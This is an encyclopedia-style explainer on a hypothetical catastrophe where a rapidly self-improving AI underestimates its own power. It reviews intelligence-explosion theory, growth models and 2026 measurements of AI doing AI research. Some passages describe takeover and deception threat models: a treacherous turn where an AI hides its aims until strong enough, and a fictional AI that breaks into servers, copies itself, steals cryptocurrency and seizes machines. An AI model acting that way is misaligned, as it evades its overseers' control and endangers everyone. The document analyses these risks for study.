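# Accidental destruction of the world by an AI that improves itself suddenly and underestimates its own power

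## What is the scenario, and where did it come from?

The accidental destruction of the world by a self-improving AI is a hypothetical catastrophe in the study of risks from artificial intelligence. An AI system makes itself far more capable within seconds or minutes but underestimates its new power. It then does something for a harmless purpose and wrecks human civilisation, or life on Earth, as a side effect that neither it nor anyone else intended. No single author seems to have put the whole scenario together, and some of its parts have been debated for much longer than others.

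In an invented example, with invented numbers, a marine institute runs an AI that designs microbes to take carbon dioxide out of seawater. The system controls an automated laboratory and an outdoor test pond. It may release designs into the pond without asking anyone, because in two years every one has died there within a day. One night it finds a way to make its own learning procedure more efficient. Each improved version then finds a better improvement, and four minutes later the system can do biology that no human team could follow. But it hasn't updated its estimates about its own work, so it still gives a new design a one in a thousand chance of surviving the night. It releases the next microbe, which survives, reaches the sea through a drain, and crowds out the plankton that nearly everything else in the ocean feeds on. By morning nobody can call the microbe back, and the collapse spreads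 from the sea to the land.

### The four parts

The first part of the scenario is a sudden jump in the AI's abilities. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or builds a better successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. Each round, from one version of the system to the next, is an improvement cycle. Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. A take-off is fast if it is over before people can respond.

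The next part of the scenario is the outdated self-model. A self-model is what a system believes about its own abilities and about what its actions will do. It can be a file, as it is at the marine institute, or just a set of habits that lead the system to treat one action as routine and another as risky. ("Believes" and "wants" describe how a system behaves and what information it acts on, whether or not it has any inner life.) Either set of beliefs can be wrong while the other is right. For example, a system might be right about how skilled it has become but wrong about what a particular microbe will do. Strictly, the scenario requires the system to misjudge what its action will do because it underestimates its own abilities.

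The remaining parts are the harmless aim, here cleaner seawater, and the destructive side effect. A side effect is any result of an action that was not part of its aim.

Removing any one part changes the scenario. If the growth takes years, the system and its owners see a long run of experiments go better than forecast and can correct the forecast. If the system's model of itself keeps pace with its growth, it foresees the disaster and either stops or goes ahead knowingly. If its aim is hostile, ignorance no longer explains the disaster. If the microbe stays in the pond, the only result is an unusually healthy culture. A single system must have all four traits, which may make it rare in mind-space, the set of all possible designs for minds.

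The most obvious doubt is about the second part, since whatever lets a system design such a microbe should also help it predict what the microbe will do. So the scenario works only if the system's power exceeds its ability to predict the results, even briefly, for at least one action.

### From the intelligence explosion to "foom"

The sudden jump has the longest written history. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence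 far behind.

The argument doesn't specify how fast the machines would improve, although the word "explosion" suggests speed. It would hold even if each generation took ten years to build, so any claim that the process would take minutes needs separate support. The argument also doesn't show that the gains get larger from one cycle to the next, which would require a model of growth.

Good was not mainly issuing a warning, either. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post about the paper, it grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Much of the paper deals with how the brain stores and recalls meaning, because Good thought that a designer of such a machine would need to understand brains or thought better. Its opening sentence is hopeful, or at least urgent: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The reservation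 in the famous passage, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, is a worry about obedience. A docile machine would tell its owners everything it knew about controlling it, but that information would be wrong if the machine's model of itself were outdated.

The term "seed AI" came next. LessWrong's *seed ai*, an entry on a discussion site where much of this debate took place, credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest full-time researchers on the dangers of advanced AI. The entry defines a seed AI as a general intelligence that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rounds, whereas Good's machine is smarter than the best humans from the start.

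The term "seed AI" dates back to at least the summer of 1998, when it appeared in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a post to the Extropians mailing list. People often date it to 2001, when Yudkowsky gave "Seed AI and the Singularity" its own section in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent AI. The 1998 post also gives a reason to expect sudden progress, which is that each increase in intelligence either makes the system efficient enough to keep improving itself or does not. Progress should therefore come as "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow, steady improvement only where humans step in or add computing power. The post rules out arguing by analogy because nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences. That may be fair, but it also means that nature offers no test of the claim about snaps.

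By 2001 the same circle called the full version of this snap a "hard takeoff". *Milestones for GISAI*, a post to another mailing list, SL4, defines the term by two conditions. The AI must be improving itself without significant further human input, and it must keep improving until it has passed human intelligence by a wide margin. The post explicitly excludes the moment when an AI first starts to modify its own code. This definition also sets no time limit, so three years of self-improvement without human help would qualify if the AI ended up well past human intelligence.

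In at least one exchange, from around early 2002, Yudkowsky was careful about pace. *Re: Seed AI milestones* separates weak self-improvement, which is ordinary learning, from strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, an already powerful outside process improves the system without getting stronger itself. In the strong kind, the process that does the improving also gets better. Yudkowsky warned that past cases of the weak kind are not a basis for predicting the pace of the strong kind, which might grow slower than exponentially at first and faster than exponentially later. This position is more modest and better supported than the one people usually associate with the idea.

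"Foom" is slang for a very fast hard takeoff. The word imitates the sound of something bursting into flames. It seems to have spread mostly through a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. The posts included Yudkowsky's "Hard Takeoff" and "Sustained Strong Recursion" and Hanson's "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans." Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* begins from Good's paragraph and ends by still calling the subject an open problem.

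This line of writing is mainly about whether an AI could become very powerful very quickly. The argument for such an intelligence explosion doesn't support the further idea that the AI would fail to notice its own power. If anything, it makes that idea harder to believe, since a system must understand fairly well how it works to rewrite itself skilfully.

### Three catastrophes that look similar

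Three other scenarios can also end in the world's destruction. In one, the system correctly predicts what its plan will do to people and goes ahead because its aims give no weight to their survival. In another, which writers on AI risk call the treacherous turn, the system has aims that its makers would not accept and behaves well until it is strong enough to win. In the third, people put a weak program in charge of something critical, such as a power grid, and it fails.

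| Scenario | What the system knows | What it wants | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental destruction | Far too little about its own new power; it does not foresee the harm | Something harmless | Destroy the world, as of a few minutes ago |
| Knowing indifference | Its power, and the harm its plan will do | Something that gives human survival no weight | Destroy the world |
| Hidden aims | Its power, and how its makers would react if they understood it | Something its makers would forbid | Too little for now, enough later |
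| Weak system in a critical job | Little beyond its task | To complete the task, if "want" applies | Little alone, a great deal through the equipment people gave it |

These differences matter for prevention. In scenarios involving indifference or hidden aims, the danger comes from what the system wants, so better values would remove it. In the accidental scenario, the system already has acceptable aims. If someone asked it beforehand whether the pond test was safe, it would sincerely say yes, and even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong. The system lacks calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right.

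The weak program in the grid is in some ways the most similar case, since it also does damage without intending to or knowing. But people gave that program its reach, and an engineer can work out its extent in advance from a wiring diagram. The self-improving system has gained new reach that neither it nor the engineer has measured.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Suppose the marine system's file had listed the chance of disaster as one in a million and the system had gone ahead anyway. Whether that is an accident or indifference depends on how much weight the system gave that risk and whether a more accurate estimate would have stopped it.

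### The time scale in two works of fiction

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, is unusually specific about how long events take. Its headings run from "1 Second" through "1 Minute" and "1 Hour" up to "1 Century", though the plot is slower than the first headings suggest. A researcher starts a training run under "1 Second" and goes out to the bars under "1 Minute". During the first hours the system, HQU, makes a slightly better choice than usual and the gains compound, but it doesn't arrive at the concept of being an agent in a world until the middle of the night. After that it breaks into an outside server and copies itself there.

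The takeover takes the following week. The system steals cryptocurrency on a Friday, rents all the computing power it can find, and by Sunday has a software flaw that gives it access to about a billion machines. Its much stronger successor finishes training on Thursday. The missiles launch in the section headed "1 Month". Gwern set out to imagine a hard takeoff using only known kinds of neural networks and known scaling effects, so the delays are mundane. Each exchange of updates between the scattered machines takes several hours, and training the successor takes days. The story proves nothing about real machines, but its takeover lasts a week even though Gwern was trying for speed and allowed the system several lucky breaks.

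HQU also belongs in a different row of the table. It knows that its makers did not intend the reward it is chasing, and it does not care. It comes to see itself as something it has not yet become. After reading a story about an evil AI called Clippy, it assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy, starts to act a little as Clippy would, and treats those actions as further evidence that it is Clippy.

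Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, comes closer to the scenario and moves much faster. Prime Intellect is a computer that must obey Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids it to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It works out a new physics in less than a minute from test data on its own experimental chips, and this physics lets it move matter at will. It tests this ability by moving a briefcase half a metre into the air, but forgets to hold it there, and the briefcase crashes back onto the table.

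Minutes later, the AI finds a 106-year-old woman dying of a morphine overdose in a nearby hospital. It restarts her heart and takes three minutes to remove every molecule of the drug. This brings back the pain of her cancer, which the AI does not yet know about. It needs more capacity to treat her further, so it spends nearly fifteen minutes copying its circuits into a block of silicon and another five on checks. This gives it roughly ten times the power. One of the first things it does next is replace every radioactive atom on Earth with a harmless one.

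That last step resembles the accidental scenario because the machine has a benevolent aim and acts across the whole planet with a power it has had for only twenty minutes. A general protests that it must have killed the crews of nuclear submarines, but they are alive because it kept their reactors' heat flowing and even corrected the ships' buoyancy for the lighter atoms. If it had been as careless here as it was with the briefcase, the novel would have contained the complete scenario. The great destruction in the book comes later and is deliberate, when Prime Intellect halts all life on some four hundred alien worlds because the aliens might one day threaten humans. Its maker, Lawrence, is the one who underestimated its power, and he admits in Williams's seventh chapter that it never occurred to him that the machine would gather so much.

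Williams's machine reaches world-changing power in under an hour, but the story relies on invented physics. Williams concedes in *Technical Background* that it had to assume a universe that permits the machine's abilities. The machine's chips signal faster than light, and without them it could not discover new physics in under a minute or grow processors by thought. The other author's scenario keeps to known effects and takes a week.

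Williams also came closest to stating the scenario's second half directly. *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, his essay about the novel, calls the novel's events an "accidental Singularity" and rejects the idea that a machine on that scale would make no mistakes. It argues that unless the machine's understanding and control are both perfect, some action will sooner or later have a result the machine did not expect. In his story *Passages in the Void* (2002), the machines are as friendly as anyone could ask, but the universe limits what they can know and do, and they drive humanity extinct by mistake. That mistake does not require a jump in ability, let alone one that takes minutes.

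The essay also holds that the possible harm from a mistake rises in proportion to the power behind it. For a product that can spread by itself, the harm may rise faster than that. At the marine institute, two years of errors did no harm because every microbe died in the pond, but a modest further gain in skill would have been enough to produce one that survived.

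## Could self-improvement run its course in seconds?

The marine institute's system took four minutes to go from ordinary competence to doing biology that no human team could follow. Whether any system could do this depends on how much each gain in ability speeds up the next, and on how long one improvement cycle takes. Simple growth models treat these two factors separately, and most of their implications can be worked out with arithmetic.

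### What the growth equation gives

The basic model treats ability as a single number, C, which starts at 1 and grows at the rate

dC/dt = kC^p

Here k is the growth rate at the start, when C equals 1, and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. Doubling ability makes progress 2^p times as fast.

If p is below 1, ability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the one before. This happens when improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. If p equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with money at a fixed rate of interest. If p is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and in the model C reaches infinity at the blow-up time, 1/((p − 1)k). Few people, if any, take the infinity literally. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats it as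 a sign that something the equation leaves out must begin to control the growth before then.

With p = 2 and a starting growth rate of 100% a year, both invented for illustration, the blow-up comes after exactly one year. The first doubling takes six months, the next takes three, and the one after that takes about six weeks. The doubling from 500 to 1,000 times the starting ability takes about nine hours. Doublings don't get as short as ten seconds until ability reaches roughly 1.6 million times its starting level.

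The exponent need not be as high as 2. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1.39 as an illustration, not a forecast. That figure comes from central estimates in the supplement to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The table below applies the same starting growth rate, 100% a year, to four exponents.

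| Exponent p | 1st doubling | 10th doubling (512 to 1,024 times) | 22nd doubling (about 2 to 4 million times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 19 years | 1,200 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1.39 | 7 months | 19 days | 18 hours |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 hours | 8 seconds |

Li and colleagues also consider a faster start, in which the first doubling of ability takes 4.5 months. Ability in their smooth equation then becomes infinite after 19 months. Even then, a doubling takes less than ten seconds only once ability has passed about four quadrillion times its starting level.

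In this model, growth within seconds comes only at the end of a long process, and stronger feedback does little to change that. With a starting growth rate of 100% a year, a blow-up within one minute would need an exponent of about 526,000. A gain in ability of a thousandth of one per cent would then make progress about 190 times faster, and no known kind of research works like that. The realistic way to get a one-minute take-off from the equation is to raise k, the starting growth rate, but that means assuming that the system's ability is growing by something like 100% a minute before self-improvement has made it any better.

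Good luck is also very unlikely to shorten the process to seconds. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate ideas that arrive at random, each multiplying ability by a fixed amount. When each idea brings a tenfold gain, 90% of the probability falls between about 7 and 57 months. But the average wait for the first idea is about 15 months, so the chance that it arrives within the first minute is less than two in a million.

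This result need not hold if self-improvement starts far below human level, which is roughly where take-off, as defined here, begins. In the example with p = 2, the system is already about 130,000 times as capable as at the start when the last four minutes begin. If the human range lay at that level, the system would spend nearly the whole year below it and then cross it in minutes. This would be a real take-off in minutes, but the system's capability would already have doubled about seventeen times, each time faster than the last. If the system had kept even a crude log of its own test results, it would have had a year of evidence that its abilities were outgrowing old estimates.

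It is also unclear what "130,000 times as capable" means, because capability can be measured on different scales. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings rise linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. The exponent p therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. The choice doesn't affect the time between two particular versions of a system, or whether there is a blow-up, as long as both scales go to infinity together. But some scales can reach infinity without a dramatic change in the system. If a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, that may only mean that its accuracy on one narrow kind of task has gone from 99.9% to 100%.

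### Why the length of a cycle matters so much

The equation assumes that every gain, however small, speeds up progress at once. Real systems improve version by version. Suppose that the first cycle takes a time T and that each later cycle takes a fixed fraction r of the one before. The total is

T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r)

If the first cycle of self-improvement takes three months and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series takes six months. If each cycle takes nine-tenths as long as the one before, the series takes two and a half years. If each takes only a hundredth as long, the total is still three months and about a day. The total can never be shorter than the first cycle, so a take-off in seconds requires a first cycle that lasts only seconds.

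Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, made an early version of this argument in 1985. In Ord's retelling, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research. Once machines do it, each doubling of their speed halves the time to the next, so the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, adding up to four years. Doublings would eventually take a second, but only after nearly four years of slower ones.

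Ord's main contribution is to treat the length of the cycle, which he calls the generation time, as a variable. He proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

He shows how sharp this is with two examples. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n of a time unit and multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of the current ability. Growth is extremely fast, but the cycle times add up to infinity, so there is no blow-up. In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a time unit and adds only 1/n to ability. This process does blow up, because its cycle times add up to only about 100 units. It matters just as much here that the blow-up can be slow. If the first cycle lasts a day, the blow-up comes after about 100 days.

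Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research, and they prove that any such delay, however short, removes the blow-up from their model. Growth is still very fast. With a three-month delay and their illustrative values, the logarithm of ability, which is roughly the number of doublings so far, doubles about every 6.4 months. They note that the proof does not cover a system that also has instantaneous feedback.

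Ord doubts that the time for each cycle of self-improvement can shrink close to zero, and he expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases. Ability first grows at the pace of human research. As machines take over more of the work, cycles get shorter and growth speeds up. Once cycles are as short as is practical, growth may settle into a faster but steady exponential, if each cycle brings the same percentage gain. Growth finally stops, perhaps because of physics, the type of hardware or algorithm, missing data, or a limitation in the AI that started the process. An explosion could therefore stop well short of the best possible mind.

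However, a take-off can be fast even if ability never becomes infinite. Suppose that each cycle adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million in five cycles. By Ord's theorem, such cycles can never lead to a blow-up if they all last equally long. But the mathematics does not determine how long a cycle lasts, so the five could take fifteen months at three months each, or five seconds at one second each.

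### How short can a cycle be?

Computing speed allows very short cycles of self-improvement. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* says that the passage to superintelligence "might be months or years, or days or seconds". The argument for "seconds" is that an ordinary processor performs billions of operations in sequence each second, while a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing. At one step per millisecond, a billion steps would take more than eleven days.

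Yudkowsky also argues that physics would allow thinking a million times as fast as a human's. At that speed a year of thought takes 31 seconds, so the marine system's four minutes would be enough for more than seven years of thought. An actual machine might not reach that speed. A large AI model may need an enormous number of operations for each small step of reasoning, and Yudkowsky concedes that the first sufficiently advanced AI might think slowly while already using much of the world's available computing power.

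In each improvement cycle, the system has to build the new version and check that it is better, as well as think of the change. Copying one terabyte, a plausible size for a large model, takes 80 seconds over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second. Four minutes would allow three such copies and nothing else. A one-gigabyte patch takes less than a tenth of a second to send, and an edit to a program already in memory takes even less time. So data transfer rules out cycles lasting seconds only if each cycle copies the whole system.

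Checking a change can take longer. Suppose a system succeeds at half of its test tasks and a change raises this to 51%. By the usual statistical standards, the system would need about 39,000 trials of each version to confirm the gain. With enough processors it could run them all at once, but the test would still last at least as long as one trial. If each trial is a research task that takes an hour of machine time, each cycle of improvement takes at least an hour. A system could skip the test, but it would risk making itself worse without noticing.

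Training is the largest obstacle. AI models get most of their ability from long training runs, in which a computer uses vast amounts of data to adjust billions of numerical settings called weights. Chan and colleagues report that these runs can take three months or more. To fit a three-month run into ten seconds, a developer would have to speed it up nearly 800,000-fold. They list ways around the problem, such as improving one model repeatedly with shorter rounds of further training, or making training itself more efficient, but say nobody knows how far these can go.

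That leaves changes that need no training, mainly edits to the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. Ord agrees that this loop can run in seconds, but thinks the gains would soon run out because the scaffold accounts for only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research. A fixed model that keeps redesigning its scaffold might find some improvements, but he thinks it very unlikely to improve without limit. He offers no experiment to support this judgement. It also leaves room for a large finite gain, which may be enough to cause an accident.

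Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from fission products that took time to break down. Without these delayed neutrons, each generation would have been slightly smaller than the last, and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast.

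Self-improvement has a similar structure, though Yudkowsky warns that the uranium example doesn't prove AI will behave the same way. Slow steps such as training runs and laboratory experiments correspond to the late neutrons. They limit the pace only until the fast steps can sustain growth alone. Ord in effect claims that loops lasting seconds die out without help from the slower ones. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could keep making large gains without new chip factories, by using better algorithms and processors that it can rent or steal.

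Yudkowsky supports this with a point about investment. An improvement that multiplies ability by 1.001 in an hour can beat one that multiplies it by 100 in a year, because the hourly gain, if the system can repeat it all year, compounds to more than 6,000-fold. A sensible system would therefore put its effort into the fast loop. But the improvement would have to work nearly 9,000 times in a row. Yudkowsky accepts that gains from rewriting code must end at some point, but argues that they would last long enough to make the AI much more powerful. The two authors agree on the mechanism but disagree about how much a system can gain before it has to wait for something slow, and neither has measured it.

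### Benthall's limit on self-modification

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2015) gives a reason to expect diminishing returns from rewriting alone. He is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which models the rate of growth in intelligence as effort divided by recalcitrance, meaning resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence while resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall points out that resistance might also grow with intelligence, as the easy discoveries run out. If both grow in proportion to intelligence, it increases at a constant rate (p = 0 in the growth equation).

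He then asks how resistant one particular skill would be. He chooses prediction because nearly every other skill depends on it, including skill at improving oneself. His ideal predictor uses Bayes' rule: it starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible explanations, and updates them as data arrive. Such a system could improve in four respects:

- **Accuracy.** It could carry out the update more exactly, but no update can be better than a perfect one.
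- **Speed.** It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- **The prior.** It has no intelligent way to change this, because by definition the prior contains only what the system has not learned from data.
- **Data.** Better data have no upper limit of usefulness, but the system has to get them from the world, which no amount of rewriting will do.

Benthall concludes that a system can't produce an intelligence explosion by modifying its own software, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware. He concedes that the argument is not decisive.

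The argument's weakest assumption is that a ceiling must be near. No update can beat a perfect one, but we can't infer from this how far today's systems fall short of perfection. For most real problems, an exact update over every possible explanation would take far too long on any computer, so working systems use rough approximations. The room for improvement could be small or vast.

Computer chess suggests that better software alone can produce large gains in ability. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a program can improve without new information from outside. According to Yudkowsky, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations per second and had a rating of about 2,700 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 with 2.4 billion operations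 per second. A player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95% against the weaker player. The machines were built very differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better software achieved far more with a fifth of the computing power. Human programmers took about a decade to find that software, though, so the example is not evidence that such gains can come quickly.

The point about the prior is true by definition, so it is less of an obstacle than it looks. If a system tries several learning procedures on data it already holds and keeps the one that predicts best, it has in practice improved its starting assumptions. In Benthall's scheme, this has to count as a more accurate use of old data, but the gain is just as large.

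The requirement for outside data holds up best, though it limits progress more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues note that recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from systems that generate their own attempts and learn from which ones succeed. An AI trying to improve its own code can learn the same way, because it can run the code. In biology, the answer may require a slow experiment. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between thinking and measuring. Many laboratories shut down at night so researchers can sleep, which suggests that thought is the scarce resource there, whereas particle accelerators and telescopes run to a full schedule.

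Yudkowsky replies that a very capable system could learn much more from the data people have already collected. That is plausible, but existing data doesn't include measurements that nobody has taken. The marine institute's system could become a superb programmer in four minutes without learning anything new about the drain in its test pond or the plankton beyond it. Benthall's argument is therefore stronger as a limit on how much a system can learn about the outside world in a few minutes than as a limit on how much it can improve at programming, the skill that the fast loop needs most.

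### Releasing ability that is already there

A system might avoid most of these delays if a single change released ability that it already had but wasn't using. In the formula for cycles, this is the case r = 0, where the total time is the length of one cycle because no chain of successors has to follow.

This need not be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, because the released ability may not help the AI make its next improvement. Better performance at one task could still be enough to cause an accident.

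Extra hardware is the simplest case. Yudkowsky imagines an incautious group that gets excited by early results and reruns its AI with a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He thinks this could take a system from improvements that fizzle out to improvements that sustain themselves, but admits that he can't put a probability on it. He also gives a reason for doubt, again from chess, where exponentially more computing power has produced only a steady rise in a fixed program's rating. If the same pattern held, a hundred thousand times the hardware would amount to about seventeen doublings, each worth a similar number of points, so the gain would be large but far less than a hundred-thousand-fold.

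Getting a program onto that many machines also takes time. Suppose the one-terabyte system from before takes 80 seconds to copy itself, every machine with a copy immediately starts making another, and no link gets congested. Reaching a hundred thousand machines then takes seventeen rounds, or almost 23 minutes. The jump could take seconds only if the hardware were already connected, loaded with the program, and idle.

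Installing better software can take far less time than developing it. The chess program Deep Rybka took years of work, but once it existed, someone with a suitable computer could have loaded it in seconds and had a far stronger player than the day before. An AI that makes such a jump in seconds has to find the change in that time as well as apply it. This requires a large improvement that is easy to find but that the developers have missed. Such improvements can exist, for example when someone sets a limit in a settings file and forgets about it. But developers look hardest for large, easy improvements, so these probably become rarer as a system matures.

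An AI might be more likely to improve suddenly by gaining a missing capacity than by becoming more efficient. Yudkowsky discusses the idea that humans outdid chimpanzees largely by crossing a single threshold, the ability to pass knowledge on. In his toy version, a thousand individuals who can pass on 1% of what they work out achieve more than a hundred million who can pass on nothing, and going from 1% to 99% adds much less. An AI that forgets everything between tasks might cross a similar threshold when it gains a lasting memory, which could take one small edit. But writing transformed human societies over centuries, as knowledge accumulated. An AI that thinks quickly would fill its new memory sooner, but it would still have to work out what to store there.

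Releasing a reserve therefore fits into four minutes much more easily than climbing all the way from human level to superintelligence. The gain is also bounded, because a single change can release only what the system had in reserve. Suppose the marine system had been designing microbes for two years under a forgotten limit that let it use only one processor in a thousand, and one night it removed the limit. It would not become a superintelligence, and it still could not destroy the world in most of the ways people attribute to superintelligence. But it might design a noticeably better microbe, and the chance of that microbe surviving the night would still be listed in its file as one in a thousand.

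## How fast does AI improve AI today, and could the pace jump?

AI companies now routinely run a slow version of the self-improvement loop that still involves people. Its speed can therefore be partly measured, though the companies hold most of the data. The best figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where an AI finds a problem and develops, tests and deploys a solution without any person taking part (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

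In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* defines this as being able to do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. On more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large chunks under close direction, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

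Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026). Claude examined how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that using AI to judge AI's work is risky and that the field has no standard method. A lenient judge could inflate the level, but leniency could explain the rise since February only if the judge had become much more lenient in that time.

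People still choose what AI research to do. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor, as they report in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November, AI systems run experiments and test some of their own ideas, while people set priorities and judge the results. In a November trial listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

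### What this does to the pace

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the work. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that 130 employees estimated they produced around four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures probably overstate the gain.

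METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, one standard economic model gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. All the models METR (2026) tried gave more than twice the output. But they assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is in doubt.

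Asking people directly gives lower numbers. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent said AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and its speed by a factor of 3. A controlled experiment would be better than either method, but METR (2026) found that its own had stopped giving a reliable signal, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI.

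The most direct evidence is METR's investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to staff, training data and the scores of unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up on well-specified tasks was about 2 times, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

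Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The index also favours tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, roughly a sustained doubling of the pace. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross it and was not close to replacing its researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the Claude Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in September. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold already. METR's own figures are inconclusive. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, as the central figures suggest, then AI alone took the pace to about 1.7 times the old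 one, but the uncertainty range extends well past 2.

### Is the loop strong enough to feed itself?

A doubled pace isn't a runaway process. If AI made research twice as fast and its help then stopped growing, progress would simply continue along a steeper line. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even with the number of researchers and the supply of computing power held fixed. In their model this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

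- **The return to research**, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to triple each year, which gives 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** On the scale they use, this is about 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research effort.** They have almost no direct evidence for this one.

The unknown number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, must make AI research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise the productivity of Anthropic's research by that much.

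Their rough answer is no. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If AI now multiplies their output by 4, the average gain is 9% per point. A fourfold increase is probably too generous, so the true average is probably even lower. But the most recent points could have brought much larger gains than the average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be growing.

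METR's report came out seven weeks later and gives one reason to think so. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At 15% per point, productivity doubles in about five points. So if the new model is less than five points above Mythos 5, the polls, taken at face value, would meet the condition. The most important number in the calculation currently rests on these polls, which METR called very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's.

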